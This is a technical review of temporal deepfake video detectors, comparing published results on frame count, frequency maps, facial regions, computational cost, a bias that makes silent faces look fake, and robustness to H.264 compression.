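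In *Learning Spatiotemporal Inconsistency via Thumbnail Layout for Face Deepfake Detection*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2024) compared runs of two, three and four frames. Their method shrinks four consecutive frames, arranges them in a 2 × 2 grid and gives the resulting thumbnail to an ordinary image network. After training on FF++, the network scored 88.09% on Celeb-DF v2 with two frames in the grid, 89.73% with three and 91.96% with four. On the full DFDC dataset, it scored 73.95%, 74.46% and 78.51%. Using fewer than four frames leaves part of the grid empty, which could account for some of the drop in scores.

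One test in *DIP* directly compares DIANet, which uses a pair of frames, with FTCN, which uses a long clip. Each detector is trained on three types of FF++ fake and tested on the fourth. DIANet averages 87.2% and FTCN 96.3%. The DIANet paper includes no such test, so the origin of the 87.2% is unclear. Zheng and colleagues reported 99.7% for FTCN in the same kind of test, so figures for a single network can differ by more than three points between papers. The gap between DIANet and FTCN is nearly three times that difference, but it reflects other differences between the two designs as well as the number of frames.

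### Measuring flicker at every pixel

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Spatial Frequency*, built a detector around the calculation in the flicker example:

1. The program tracks the face through 32 consecutive frames and cuts the same fixed area out of all of them, so movement within the crop remains.
2. It runs a median filter over each frame, subtracts the filtered picture from the original and converts the remainder to greyscale.
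3. It applies a Fourier transform to the 32 values of each pixel and keeps 16 magnitudes. The result is a stack of 16 maps of the face, one for each rate of change.
4. A ResNet-50 processes the stack. An added module, the attention proposal module, uses the stack and the network's features to choose the centres of five square patches, each 88 pixels wide. The same ResNet then processes each patch.
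5. A 3D network processes the original 32 frames. Between its stages, the program adds in the features of the whole-face maps and the five patches.
6. Two small transformers relate the combined features, one over positions on the face and the other over time. A classifier uses both outputs.

The median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. Without it, ordinary movement would hide the flicker. If the edge of a lip crosses a pixel halfway through the clip and changes its brightness from 180 to 100, the transform gives magnitudes of about 126 and 103 in bins 7 and 9, while the flicker's peak is only 32. A median filter leaves a clean edge intact. If a row of pixels has the values 180, 180, 180, 100, 100, 100, a filter three pixels wide returns the same row, so subtracting the filtered row from the original leaves zeros wherever the lip is. A mean filter would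 blur the edge and leave remainders of about 27 and −27 that move with the lip.

In tests on a type of fake left out of training, a plain ResNet-50 given the stack of maps averaged 62.25% without a filter, 89.81% with a mean filter and 92.34% with a median filter. But if a whole patch of cheek brightens and darkens together, the median changes with it, and subtracting it removes the flicker. That kind of flicker can reach the classifier only through the 3D network.

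The transform also produces a phase, which records where in its cycle a pixel starts. Phase alone scored 55.34%, close to guessing, and adding it to the magnitudes lowered the average from 92.34% to 89.36%. This makes sense because starting the clip one frame later shifts the phase of the example flicker by a quarter of a cycle, while the magnitude stays at 32. But without phase, the maps cannot show whether neighbouring pixels brighten together or one brightens as the other darkens.

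Kim and colleagues also found that performance rose with the "frame interval" of the transform and levelled off at 8 for every type of forgery except FaceSwap. The term is ambiguous. If it means the spacing between sampled frames, slow changes were more useful than fast ones, because sampling every fourth or eighth frame completely removes the flicker in the example. If it means the length of the window, eight frames contain most of the useful signal.

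### How much the frequency maps contribute

Step 5 uses Zheng and colleagues' 3D network with its weights frozen, and the transformer over time also starts from their trained weights. Kim and colleagues trained reduced versions of the detector on FF++ and tested them on Celeb-DF v2.

| Parts in use | AUC on Celeb-DF v2 (%) |
|---|---|
| Frequency features only | 59.7 |
| Plus the 3D network | 66.6 |
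| Plus the transformer over positions | 70.7 |
| Plus the transformer over time, without the one over positions | 88.2 |
| Complete detector | 89.7 |

The frequency features did well on types of fake they had not been trained on within FF++, where all the types share the same source videos, but on their own they barely generalised to a different dataset. Adding the temporal transformer brought the largest improvement. A test with shuffled frames showed that the final detector depends on frame order, but part of that dependence comes from the FTCN components.

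The frequency features seem to add something to the 3D network. The detector scored 89.7% on Celeb-DF v2 with an exchange between the two and 85.1% without it. Adding the two sets of features together gave only 68.2%, so the way of combining them matters a great deal. The successful version first passes the frequency features through learned layers. The last of these starts with all its weights at zero, so the frozen network initially works as before and the new features come in gradually. On DFDC, the exchange made no real difference (75.4% without it and 75.2% with it).

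### Which regions of the face help

Before building the full detector, Kim and colleagues trained a small ResNet-18 on the frequency maps of either the whole face or one 66 by 66 pixel patch. Each column below gives the AUC on one type of fake for a model trained on the other three.

| Region | Deepfakes | FaceSwap | Face2Face | NeuralTextures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole face | 96.5 | 77.7 | 93.9 | 93.3 | 90.3 |
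| Left eye | 99.1 | 85.8 | 93.4 | 94.3 | 93.2 |
| Right eye | 96.6 | 70.2 | 89.9 | 92.8 | 87.5 |
| Nose | 99.8 | 78.8 | 93.3 | 95.1 | 91.7 |
| Lips | 84.5 | 59.4 | 94.3 | 96.4 | 83.7 |
| Left side | 96.1 | 70.7 | 93.3 | 96.3 | 89.1 |
| Right side | 93.9 | 62.4 | 86.8 | 92.4 | 83.9 |

The published average for the lips is 91.1%, but the four scores average 83.7%. The best region was the nose for Deepfakes, the left eye for FaceSwap and the lips for the two reenactment methods. The lips result makes sense for NeuralTextures, which alters only the mouth.

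The difference between the two eyes is harder to explain. The left eye scored almost 16 points higher than the right on FaceSwap, and the left patches scored higher than the right ones in all eight comparisons. That is unlikely to be chance, yet there is no obvious reason why a manipulation tool would treat the two halves of a face differently. The cause may lie in the source footage, such as the lighting or the direction people face. The left eye's lead over the whole face, 2.9 points, is also small next to the gap between the eyes. Replacing the ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50 alone raised the whole-face score to 92.3%.

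In the full detector, the network learns to choose its own patches using only the labels "real" and "fake". During training, the module compares how strongly the classification error responds to the left and right halves of each patch, then shifts the patch towards the more responsive half. It adjusts the vertical position in the same way. The table gives AUC after training on FF++.

| Patches | Celeb-DF v2 | DFDC | DeeperForensics |
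|---|---|---|---|
| None, whole face only | 88.2 | 74.7 | 99.4 |
| Five crops at facial landmarks | 81.6 | 73.8 | 99.4 |
| Five learned patches | 89.7 | 75.2 | 99.4 |
| Learned patches without the whole face | 85.6 | 74.0 | 99.1 |

The landmark crops covered the two eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth, located by RetinaFace, the face detector that DIANet also uses. They did 6.6 points worse than no patches on Celeb-DF v2 but made little difference on the other two collections. The learned patches gained 1.5 points on Celeb-DF v2. This gain is uncertain because results varied by more than that with the number of patches: one, three, five and seven patches gave 89.3%, 88.4%, 89.7% and 87.1%. Across five test collections, five patches averaged 0.6 points more than none.

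The test of single patches mildly supports DIANet's choice of four fixed regions, because the best patch for every type of fake was an eye, the nose or the lips, all of which DIANet covers. A detector restricted to any one of them would have done badly on some type of fake. The results with landmark crops are evidence against fixed regions, at least on unfamiliar fakes. When Hu and colleagues removed regions from DIANet, they measured the drop in performance on the same kinds of fake the network had trained on. Fixed regions may help with familiar fakes but make a network depend on details that do not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

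DIANet's boxes follow the eyes, nose and mouth from frame to frame, whereas the patches on the frequency maps stay in one place for the whole clip, so a turning head can move an eye out of them. DIANet also compares features instead of rates of change. The obvious experiment would be to give DIANet's local branch learned boxes, but no one seems to have published an attempt. Fixed regions are still in use. For example, *Face2Parts*, from 2026, processes the frame, the face, the lips, each eye and the nose.

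### What the extra frames cost

Kim and colleagues measured the cost of four clip-based detectors on the same graphics processor, an Nvidia A100. The figures are for one clip.

| Detector | Billions of operations | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| FTCN | 136.2 | 14.33 |
| Pixel-wise temporal frequency detector | 192.9 | 50.05 |
| AltFreezing | 229.4 | 34.38 |
| StyleFlow | 4,823.2 | 1,861.60 |

They describe their detector as more efficient than the others, but FTCN is more efficient on both measures and AltFreezing is faster. StyleFlow is so inefficient partly because it needs a separate large encoder.

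Hu and colleagues published no running time, operation count or number of weights for DIANet. The sizes of its feature maps imply that the cross-reference module needs roughly one billion multiplications, if each filter covers one position. The extractor probably needs more, since it processes both frames. *A Spatial-Frequency Aware Multi-Scale Fusion Network for Real-Time Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports that typical single-image detectors need under 10 billion operations, and that the lightweight network it proposes needs 1.27 billion. If DIANet's extractor needed 10 billion per frame, the whole network would need about 21 billion per pair. The true figure could be higher, because the extractor keeps a finer grid than a standard ResNet.

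Scoring a pair therefore takes much less computation than scoring a clip, but not necessarily less per frame. FTCN uses 136.2 billion operations for 32 frames, or about 4.3 billion per frame. DIANet would need up to about 670 billion to score 32 target frames, each with its own reference frame. Comparing pairs saves computation only if the detector scores just a few pairs.

The thumbnail method reduces the computation a clip needs by shrinking its frames. Xu and colleagues report 67.5 billion operations for four frames in one thumbnail, against 296.6 billion for a 3D ResNet-50 and 628 billion for a video transformer called ViViT. Papers do not always count operations the same way, so these figures may not be exactly comparable with Kim and colleagues'. Fitting nine frames instead of four into a thumbnail of the same size lowered AUC on Celeb-DF v2 from 91.96% to 85.57%. With every frame at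 full size, four frames gave 92.10% for 290 billion operations and nine gave 93.13% for 540 billion, so gaining about one point took nearly twice the computation.

The number of weights is a poor guide to speed. *Unleashing Vision-Language Semantics for Deepfake Video Detection* (2026) lists 26.6 million weights for FTCN and 0.078 million for RepDFD, a newer detector, yet RepDFD takes 42.3 milliseconds to run. RepDFD's figure probably leaves out a large pre-trained model that it uses without changing.

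The way a detector samples frames can affect the processing time for a whole video more than its network does. A ten-second video contains nine complete FTCN clips, which would take about 130 milliseconds on the A100, and longer videos take more time. *CUPID* (2026) compared two detectors that check whether a video really shows a particular person. One slides a window of frames along the entire video and took 4.961 seconds on average over 2,092 videos. The other, CUPID, takes ten frames from each video regardless of length and needed 0.155 seconds. But ten frames spread over a ten-second video are about a second apart, so this sampling would miss the cheek's flicker.

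## Do these detectors respond to manipulation or to something else?

A detector that processes 32 frames can still base its decision on a flaw visible in a single frame, such as a blurred border. It may also learn how people in the fake training videos tend to behave. If they blink less than people in the real videos, a network can score well by detecting blinks, but it will then flag real people who seldom blink.

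A detector can score well on tests while responding to something other than manipulation, though papers often treat high scores as ruling this out. For example, *Deepfake Detection in Social Media* (2026) takes the results of a video network called R3D-18 as confirmation that such networks capture inconsistencies between frames, and lists blinking patterns among the strongest signals. Surveys tend to describe detectors by what they were designed to do. *A Survey of Defenses Against AI-Generated Visual Media* (2024) describes DIANet as exploring global and local inconsistency between frames. Hu and colleagues built it to do this, but the trained network may respond to something else.

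### Putting the frames in random order

One common check is to shuffle the frames of a clip and score it again. A frame-based detector that averages its frame scores gives the same score, because an average does not depend on order. If a temporal detector's score barely changes, it is probably doing something close to averaging too.

Ganiyusufoglu, Ngô and colleagues (2020), in *Spatio-temporal Features for Generalized Detection of Deepfake Videos*, ran this check on a recurrent network and on R3D-18, whose filters span space and time. They picked 95 real and 72 fake clips with plenty of head movement. They also mirrored every second frame, which makes the face flip back and forth. The table shows the log-loss, which is low when a network gives the correct label a high probability, and 0.69 when it always outputs 50%.

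| Network | Clips | Original | Shuffled | Every second frame mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | Real | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Recurrent | Fake | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| R3D-18 | Real | 0.32 | 0.65 | 1.66 |
| R3D-18 | Fake | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

Shuffling the frames hardly affected the recurrent network. A similar recurrent network in the same paper did better than image networks on unfamiliar fakes. When Deepfakes videos were left out of training, it caught 71% of those in FF++, compared with 21% for XceptionNet. Ganiyusufoglu and colleagues attribute this to modelling relations over time. The shuffling result suggests that frame order contributed little to the improvement, although the two recurrent networks had different layers and training data.

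R3D-18 depends on frame order. Its loss doubled on real clips and fell on fake ones because it labelled more clips of both kinds as fake. It evidently responds when one frame does not follow from the last, but this does not show that it detects ordinary fakes this way, since their flaws are much subtler than a face that flips every third of a second.

Kim and colleagues shuffled the 32 input frames of their detector, which looks for flicker at each pixel. Its AUC fell from 99.6% to 56.0% on FF++ and from 89.7% to 57.8% on Celeb-DF v2. Shuffling also lowered AltFreezing's AUC on FF++ from 99.7% to 62.2%. Kim and colleagues conclude that their detector relies on changes over time and not on static appearance.

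A large drop is harder to interpret than no drop, because shuffling itself creates inconsistency. Suppose a real mouth opens and closes smoothly, with openings of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 in successive frames. The changes between neighbouring frames add up to 7. In the random order 3, 0, 4, 1, 2, 1, 3, 2, they add up to 15, and the movement no longer looks natural. In *Vulnerability-Aware Spatio-Temporal Learning for Generalizable Deepfake Video Detection*, Nguyen, Astrid and colleagues (2025) make this objection to a training method that uses shuffled clips as artificial fakes, and show examples with obvious jumps between frames.

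Shuffled clips are unlike anything in the training data, so a network may give them meaningless scores even if it normally relies on blended borders. AUC also does not show which scores changed, because it falls towards 50% whether real clips start to look fake or fakes start to look real. Ganiyusufoglu and colleagues reported results for real and fake clips separately, which makes their smaller experiment more informative on this point.

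The shuffling test also doesn't show whether a detector responds to manipulation or to the person's behaviour. A detector that only measured how much the mouth moves would also give different scores after shuffling, since the movement in the example doubles. The result from Kim and colleagues is therefore good evidence that frame order affects their detector's output, but weak evidence about which changes over time it uses. They also report that reflections on a pair of glasses caused the detector to classify genuine frames as fake. A reflection can come and go as the head moves, so frames can change in this way without any manipulation.

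The shuffling test does not suit DIANet, which compares only two frames. The nearest equivalent is the duplicated-frame control, which Hu and colleagues did not include in their ablation.

### The same person, speaking and silent

A better way to find out what a detector responds to is to change something that has no bearing on whether the video is real. *When Stillness Looks Fake* (Cascone, Cascone et al., 2026) uses recordings of real conversations and compares the scores that detectors give the same person while talking and while listening. Since every video is genuine, a detector that responds only to manipulation should give similar scores in both states.

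They ran 16 publicly released detectors without retraining them. Ten were temporal and six were frame-based, and all had used the real videos of FF++ in training. The conversations came from three collections:

- **Seamless Interaction** has two-person conversations in controlled settings. The study used 99 participants and identified speech from each person's own audio track.
- **RealTalk** has two-person conversations from YouTube, with 937 participants. The speech labels come from software that looks partly at the lips.
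- **AMI** has four-person meetings filmed with close-up cameras, with 124 participants and hand-made transcripts.

The labels in RealTalk could have biased the choice of silent clips towards very still mouths. The other two collections avoid this risk because their labels do not depend on the picture.

Cascone and colleagues cut the recordings into four-second windows. A window counts as speaking if the person talks for at least 85% of it, and as silent if the person says nothing during it or in the second before or after it. The person in a silent window may still smile, nod or move their lips.

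Their main measure compares windows within one person:

A = 100 × average over people of (share of silent–speaking pairs in which the silent window gets the higher fake score)

Ties count as half. Suppose a detector gives one person's silent windows scores of 0.3 and 0.6, and their speaking windows 0.2 and 0.4. The silent window scores higher in three of the four pairs, so this person contributes 75%. A detector whose scores don't depend on speech would average 50%. Comparing windows from the same person removes most of the influence of lighting, camera, skin and face shape, which would affect a comparison between different people talking and listening.

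On RealTalk, all 16 detectors scored people as more fake when they were silent, by a statistically significant margin. On each of the other two collections, 14 of the 16 did. The table shows results for eight of the detectors, in percent.

| Detector | What it processes | Seamless | RealTalk | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealForensics | Runs of 25 frames | 87.9 | 86.2 | 77.2 |
| TALL | Four frames in one thumbnail | 75.6 | 77.8 | 71.8 |
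| DFD-FCG | Ten frames, through a pre-trained image network | 74.6 | 76.3 | 62.5 |
| LipForensics | Runs of 25 frames of the mouth only | 69.5 | 67.5 | 70.2 |
| SBI | Single frames | 64.7 | 66.3 | 60.9 |
| GenD-CLIP | Single frames, through a pre-trained image network | 58.1 | 65.0 | 53.5 |
| TFCU | Groups of four frames, with a decision for each frame | 52.9 | 58.4 | 58.0 |
| FTCN | Each position over time | 58.8 | 52.3 | 60.4 |

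These figures describe rankings, and a small shift in ranking need not lead to false alarms. To measure false alarms, Cascone and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it would flag about 5% of the real windows in a collection. On RealTalk, the median false-positive rate was 7.4% for silent windows and 2.8% for speaking ones, and all 16 detectors had a higher rate on silent windows. The medians were 6.9% and 3.8% on Seamless, and 6.7% and 3.2% on AMI.

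Someone using a released detector would more likely keep a threshold chosen on FF++, which gives much higher error rates. With a threshold that flags 5% of the real FF++ test videos, DFD-FCG flagged 43.4% of the silent windows in the larger part of RealTalk and 12.8% of the speaking ones. Most of the increase from 5% probably comes from the unfamiliar footage, but silence more than triples the error rate.

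### Movement over time carries most of the bias

The detectors with the largest biases on RealTalk combine frames. DFD-FCG uses a frozen copy of CLIP, an image network that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions. Three of the frame-based detectors also use CLIP, but their figures on RealTalk are between 60.0% and 66.9%, compared with 76.3% for DFD-FCG.

DFD-FCG has separate temporal and spatial outputs, so the two can also be compared within one model. On Seamless, the temporal output gave 75.8%, while the spatial output gave 53.4%, which is compatible with no bias. The gap was similar on AMI, at 64.8% and 48.8%. On RealTalk, the spatial output did show some bias, with 63.7% against 73.9% for the temporal output. Most of the bias in this model therefore comes from the temporal part, but a still mouth can also affect a judgement based on single frames.

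A closed mouth is visible in one frame, but people also close their mouths while they talk. Cascone and colleagues found that movement separates the two states better than openness does. To measure movement, they located the inner edge of the lips in each frame and computed the area it encloses, scaled by the distance between the eyes. They then took

M = log( average change in lip area per second )

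where the change counts as positive whether the mouth opens or closes. In one participant's windows, M was −1.61 during speech and −5.63 during silence, which means that the lip area changed about 56 times as fast during speech. On AMI, M ranked the speaking window above the silent one in 95.2% of pairs from the same person, while average mouth opening did so in 83.4%.

People who listen also nod more or look elsewhere, so something other than the mouth might explain the gap in false positives. Cascone and colleagues tested this with 43 measurements of the mouth, head, eyes, upper face, other facial areas and image quality. In 14 of 16 comparisons, adding all the other measurements to those of the mouth explained at most one more percentage point of the gap. An experiment that altered only lip movement indicates that this movement is one cause of the scores given by DFD-FCG and TALL.

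The evidence is less clear for the other detectors. In silent windows, much of the measured lip movement is noise from the software that locates the lips. On RealTalk, 11 of 15 detectors' scores fell there as measured movement rose. After corrections for head movement, landmark noise, sharpness and video coding, only DFD-FCG still showed the pattern on all three collections.

FTCN has the smallest bias on RealTalk. Its filters mostly follow one position at a time, and Cascone and colleagues suggest that it is less affected because it does not capture the shape of the mouth. They did not test this explanation. FTCN still shows the bias on Seamless, where it flagged 6.8% of silent windows and 2.5% of speaking ones, a wider gap than the median detector's.

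### The shortcut in FaceForensics++

The real faces used to train all 16 detectors came from FF++, so Cascone and colleagues measured mouth movement in 10,709 three-second clips from its training videos. In fake clips, the lip area changed at about 79% of the rate in real ones. They then retrained DFD-FCG on one type of fake at a time, with three training runs for each, and measured its bias on RealTalk.

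| Fakes used for training | Mouth movement relative to real clips | Bias of the retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 67% | 78.3% |
| NeuralTextures | 75% | 76.6% |
| Face2Face | 77% | 78.4% |
| FaceSwap | 98% | 51.6% |
| All four | 79% | 75.9% |

FaceSwap leaves mouth movement almost unchanged, and training on it alone removed the bias. But the resulting detector was worse, with an average AUC of 83.0% over the four manipulation types, compared with 93.3% after training on Deepfakes alone. Training on FaceSwap is therefore not a solution, and the types differ in many ways besides mouth movement.

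A second experiment kept the mixture of types fixed. From each type, Cascone and colleagues selected the 250 fakes whose mouths moved most, given the movement in the original videos, and the 250 whose mouths moved least. The detector trained on the fakes with more movement had a bias of 70.2% on RealTalk and 66.7% on Seamless. The detector trained on the fakes with less movement had a bias of 79.5% on RealTalk and 81.6% on Seamless. The two sets of fakes may also differ in how well the tools rendered them, but the difference in bias is in the direction expected if the detectors rely on the shortcut.

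Much of the bias remained even with the livelier fakes. The other part of the explanation is that FF++ contains almost no real people sitting still and listening. Only about 10 of its 2,142 real training clips have as little mouth movement as a typical silent window in RealTalk. With real and fake clips weighted equally, 67% of the stillest 2% of clips are fake. Stillness is therefore associated with fakes in FF++, but a network that learns this association will label real listeners as fake.

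### Why the test videos hide the problem

The FF++ test videos come from the same sources and the same four tools as the training videos, so the association holds there too. A detector that uses it loses no accuracy on the test set and may gain a little.

To see how little the test reveals, Cascone and colleagues adjusted only the final step of eight detectors, which turns features into a score. They used labelled speech from RealTalk to cancel the preference for speaking faces. On other people from RealTalk, this brought the preference to between 45% and 55% in seven of the eight detectors, with RealForensics going from 86.2% to 47.1%. In seven detectors, the AUC on the FF++ test changed by between 0.01 and 0.12 points, and two training runs of the same DFD-FCG recipe can differ by as much.

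FF++ has only 140 real test videos, which adds to the difficulty. Even if two versions of a detector agreed on all of them, they could still disagree on up to about 2% of real videos in general.

Choosing the version of a detector that scores best on FF++ does not remove the bias towards speaking faces. Cascone and colleagues trained 285 alternative final steps for each of the eight detectors, using only FF++. For every detector, the version with the highest test AUC still favoured speaking faces. Three detectors had versions with little or no bias, but these did not have the highest test AUC.

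Papers often rank detectors by AUC differences of about this size. For example, DIANet leads the Two-branch network by 0.1 points on HQ video. Two versions of one detector could differ by that little and still treat a listener's face quite differently.

### How far a correction goes

Cascone and colleagues also tried to remove the bias without speech labels. Let x be the features that a detector computes for a clip, s its original score, and μ the average features of the FF++ training videos. The corrected score is

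s′ = s − w · (x − μ)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each feature, chosen so that the score would no longer rise as a person's mouth movement fell in a calibration group of 323 people from RealTalk, while scores on FF++ changed as little as possible. Once w is set, scoring a video does not require measuring mouth movement.

On 290 new people from RealTalk, the correction lowered the median bias of 14 detectors from 65.7% to 49.3%. It transferred less well to other footage. On AMI the median fell from 62.0% to 47.5%, but only six of the 14 detectors ended between 45% and 55%. One network overshot, from 68.9% to 29.5%, and so rated speaking people as more fake. On Seamless only three detectors ended between 45% and 55%.

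Equal rankings did not produce equal false alarms. With thresholds from FF++, the correction reduced the median gap in false-alarm rates between silent and speaking windows on RealTalk from 10.6 to 3.9 percentage points. It also lowered detection of fakes that two animation tools had made from footage of silent people, with median losses of 8.9 and 7.7 points, because the detectors had partly relied on stillness to spot them.

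On ordinary test sets, AUC fell much less, by a median of 0.05 points on FF++ and 0.20 on Celeb-DF v2. If the detectors had relied mainly on mouth movement to tell real from fake, weakening the link should have lowered AUC far more. Most of their accuracy on these test sets therefore seems to come from other cues, some of which may be genuine traces of manipulation. However, the features still contain information about the mouth, so the correction hides the dependence without removing what the network learned. Cascone and colleagues conclude that a lasting solution will probably need real training videos with the full range of mouth movement.

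### A module that watches the mouth

DIANet was not among the detectors tested, so whether it shares the bias is unknown, but there are reasons to suspect it does. Hu and colleagues trained it on FF++, and its local branch receives the mouth from two frames up to half a second apart. The two mouths will often differ when the person is speaking and will be nearly identical when the person is silent, so the branch could learn that a still mouth suggests a fake.

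The bias in the tested detectors is the opposite of what one would expect from a network designed to find mismatched frames, which is that it would make its mistakes on talkers, whose mouths change most. A comparison module can learn the detectors' bias as easily as the intended rule, because the training labels do not specify whether a large difference or a small one is suspicious.

There are also reasons for doubt. Two frames contain much less information about movement than a run of 25. Dropping the mouth from the local branch lowered DIANet's AUC by only a third of a point, which may mean that it made little use of the mouth. But Hu and colleagues measured that drop on FF++, where relying on stillness would have helped the detector score well, so the ablation could not distinguish a useful mouth cue from a harmful one.

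Focusing on the mouth does not by itself determine the size of a detector's bias. LipForensics processes only the mouth, and on RealTalk its bias is ten points smaller than that of TALL, which processes the whole face. LipForensics was first trained on videos of people speaking single words, but so was RealForensics, which has the largest bias on RealTalk.

A simple test of DIANet would score pairs of frames from real people, some taken while they talk and some while they listen, and compare the scores within each person. Without public code or weights, someone would first have to rebuild the network.

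## How well do the cues hold up on low-quality video?

Platforms such as YouTube and Facebook re-encode uploaded videos, and a video shared across platforms may be re-encoded several times. The two compressed grades of FF++ imitate this with H.264, a codec that saves space by describing most of each frame in terms of neighbouring frames. Compression therefore alters the differences between frames that these detectors rely on. It may remove the faint flicker of a face swap or add flicker to a genuine face.

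### What H.264 does to the difference between two frames

An H.264 encoder divides each frame into blocks. For most blocks, it finds a similar patch in a frame it has already encoded, stores the patch's location and subtracts the patch from the block. It converts the remaining difference, in squares of 4 by 4 or 8 by 8 pixels, into coefficients that describe patterns from smooth to fine. It then divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. The decoder multiplies the whole numbers by the step size, converts them back into pixel differences and adds these to a copy of the patch.

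Compression loses detail when it rounds values to multiples of a step size. This step doubles with every increase of six in the quality setting, so it is about 9 at setting 23, which FF++ uses for HQ, and 64 at setting 40, which it uses for LQ. Real encoders vary the step between frames and blocks, so these are only typical values.

LQ compression can erase a weak texture mismatch while preserving a strong one. If a 4 by 4 patch of synthetic cheek brightens by 2 levels from one frame to the next, the difference becomes a single coefficient of 8. On HQ, 8/9 rounds to 1, and the decoded patch brightens by 2.25 levels. On LQ, 8/64 rounds to 0, and the decoder repeats the old patch. The patch has to change by about 8 levels for any change to survive on LQ. A fake lip texture that darkens by 15 levels gives a coefficient of 60, which rounds to 1 and is decoded as a darkening of 16.

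Flicker in a single pixel is more easily lost. A change of 2 levels in one pixel of the patch spreads over 16 coefficients of roughly 0.5 each, which all round to zero even in HQ video.

The same rounding can also create flicker in real video. If a real cheek turns towards a lamp and brightens by a quarter of a level per frame, the LQ encoder repeats the same patch for about 32 frames, by which time it is 8 levels too dark. The next coefficient then rounds to 1 and the patch jumps by 16 levels, which makes it 8 levels too bright. This jump is as large as the one from the fake lip, although the real change was smooth.

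Encoders also insert I-frames, which store the whole picture without referring to any other frame. Skin texture that has built up through many small corrections can therefore change suddenly at an I-frame. *Evaluating the Effect of Compression on Video Temporal Consistency* (2026), a study of H.264 and three other codecs, lists flicker, jitter and "floating" textures among the distortions that compression introduces over time. A texture floats when the encoder keeps copying it to the same place while the head beneath it moves.

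Position jitter should survive compression better than faint flicker, at least along strong edges. If a swapped face shifts by a pixel between frames, the brightness at the edge of the lips can change by 80 levels, a difference large enough to remain even in LQ video. The same shift changes the brightness of a smooth cheek very little, so the encoder may encode the cheek as if it hadn't moved.

Kim and colleagues measured the overall effect of compression with their detector's pixel-by-pixel Fourier transform. Slow changes in brightness were about as strong in compressed videos as in raw ones, but fast changes grew weaker as compression increased. On average, compression therefore seems to remove more fast flicker than it adds. However, a detector has to separate flicker caused by manipulation from flicker caused by the codec, and an average over pixels cannot do this.

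### DIANet on heavily compressed video

Hu and colleagues tested DIANet on LQ video because fake videos lose quality as people download and re-upload them. They trained it on LQ in one test and on HQ in another. The second test is closer to using a detector on a video of unknown quality. The table gives AUC in percent. DSP-FWA and Face X-ray are image detectors that look for traces of warping and blending. These results date from 2021, and several later networks have higher LQ scores.

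| Detector | Trained and tested on HQ | Trained on HQ, tested on LQ | Trained and tested on LQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSP-FWA | 56.9 | 62.0 | 59.2 |
| Face X-ray | 87.4 | 72.8 | 61.6 |
| XceptionNet | 96.3 | 87.3 | 89.3 |
| Two-branch | 98.7 | – | 86.6 |
| F3-Net | 98.1 | – | 93.3 |
| DIANet | 98.8 | 90.4 | 94.5 |

DIANet has the highest score in every column. Hu and colleagues conclude that inconsistencies between frames are "more robust to video quality" than the features other detectors use, citing the poor results of DSP-FWA and Face X-ray in the middle column.

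Only Face X-ray fits that argument, with a loss of 14.6 points. DSP-FWA was close to guessing on HQ and did slightly better on LQ, so compression doesn't explain its low score. The more relevant comparison is with the frame-based XceptionNet, which loses 9.0 points between HQ and LQ, while DIANet loses 8.4. This 0.6-point difference is smaller than the variation between DIANet's totals in different tables of the paper.

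DIANet's results look less favourable when we count errors. Given one fake and one real frame, it ranks 1.2% of pairs wrongly on HQ and 9.6% on LQ, an eightfold increase. XceptionNet's share rises from 3.7% to 12.7%, a factor of about 3.4. DIANet is still the better detector on LQ, but it does not seem to be much less sensitive to compression than XceptionNet.

DIANet averaged 93.4% on LQ even without its cross-reference module, but Hu and colleagues trained and tested this reduced network only on LQ. To support their claim about robustness, they would need to show that its performance drops more than the full network's when both are trained on HQ and tested on LQ.

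The recurrent Two-branch network scores 12.1 points lower on LQ than on HQ, even though it was trained separately on each. Using several frames is evidently not enough to make a detector hold up on low-quality video.

Some evidence between frames seems to survive this level of compression. DIANet's module and the temporal part of Gu and colleagues' subtraction network both improved detection on LQ videos, though both networks had trained on LQ. DIANet gained 4.1 points on LQ videos when it trained on LQ instead of HQ, twice XceptionNet's gain, which suggests DIANet relied more than XceptionNet on details that differ between the two grades.

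### Temporal detectors under other kinds of damage

Kim and colleagues tested several detectors on videos they had degraded at five levels of severity. The table gives video-level AUC in percent, averaged over the levels.

| Detector | Undamaged | Blur | Resizing | Video compression | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XceptionNet | 99.8 | 60.2 | 74.2 | 62.1 | 53.8 |
| Recurrent network (CNN-GRU) | 99.9 | 71.5 | 86.5 | 74.5 | 47.9 |
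| FTCN | 99.5 | 95.0 | 94.8 | 83.7 | 53.8 |
| Pixel-wise temporal frequency detector | 99.7 | 97.3 | 97.5 | 88.0 | 55.0 |
| LipForensics | 99.6 | 96.7 | 95.8 | 90.9 | 64.3 |

Blur and resizing hardly affect the three best temporal detectors. Both operations treat every frame the same way, so they remove fine detail but leave much of the change over time. FTCN alone scores about 95%, and the frequency detector probably gets much of its resistance to blur and resizing from the frozen FTCN network it contains.

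Compression and noise disturb the order of events in time, and the frequency detector does worse on such video. Kim and colleagues report that its performance drops a lot as compression approaches the strongest level, though the average of 88.0% partly hides this. They attribute the drop to compression merging neighbouring pixels, which weakens the small movements that the Fourier transform measures. Random noise adds a new error to every pixel in every frame and leaves most of the detectors close to guessing.

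The results still favour temporal detectors over single-frame ones. Under compression, XceptionNet's AUC is about 26 points lower than the frequency detector's and 29 points lower than LipForensics'. But the recurrent network's AUC is only 12 points higher than XceptionNet's, and LipForensics, the most robust detector here, processes only the mouth.

These figures are hard to combine with those from other papers. XceptionNet averages 62.1% over the five compression levels, but it scores 87.3% on LQ in Hu and colleagues' test. Kim and colleagues count raw video as undamaged and use a different severity scale, so "compression" refers to different tests in different papers.

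In the more recent *Deepfake Detection in Social Media*, Rashidi, Ali and Rahman conclude that temporal artifacts provide a signal that survives re-encoding by social media, but their experiments do not vary video compression. Their network loses 1.4 points of accuracy on high-quality fakes, while XceptionNet loses 5.2. "Quality" in this study means the resolution of the face generator's output, 64 by 64 or 128 by 128 pixels. In the limitations section, they mention that compression and changes of frame rate may hurt performance.

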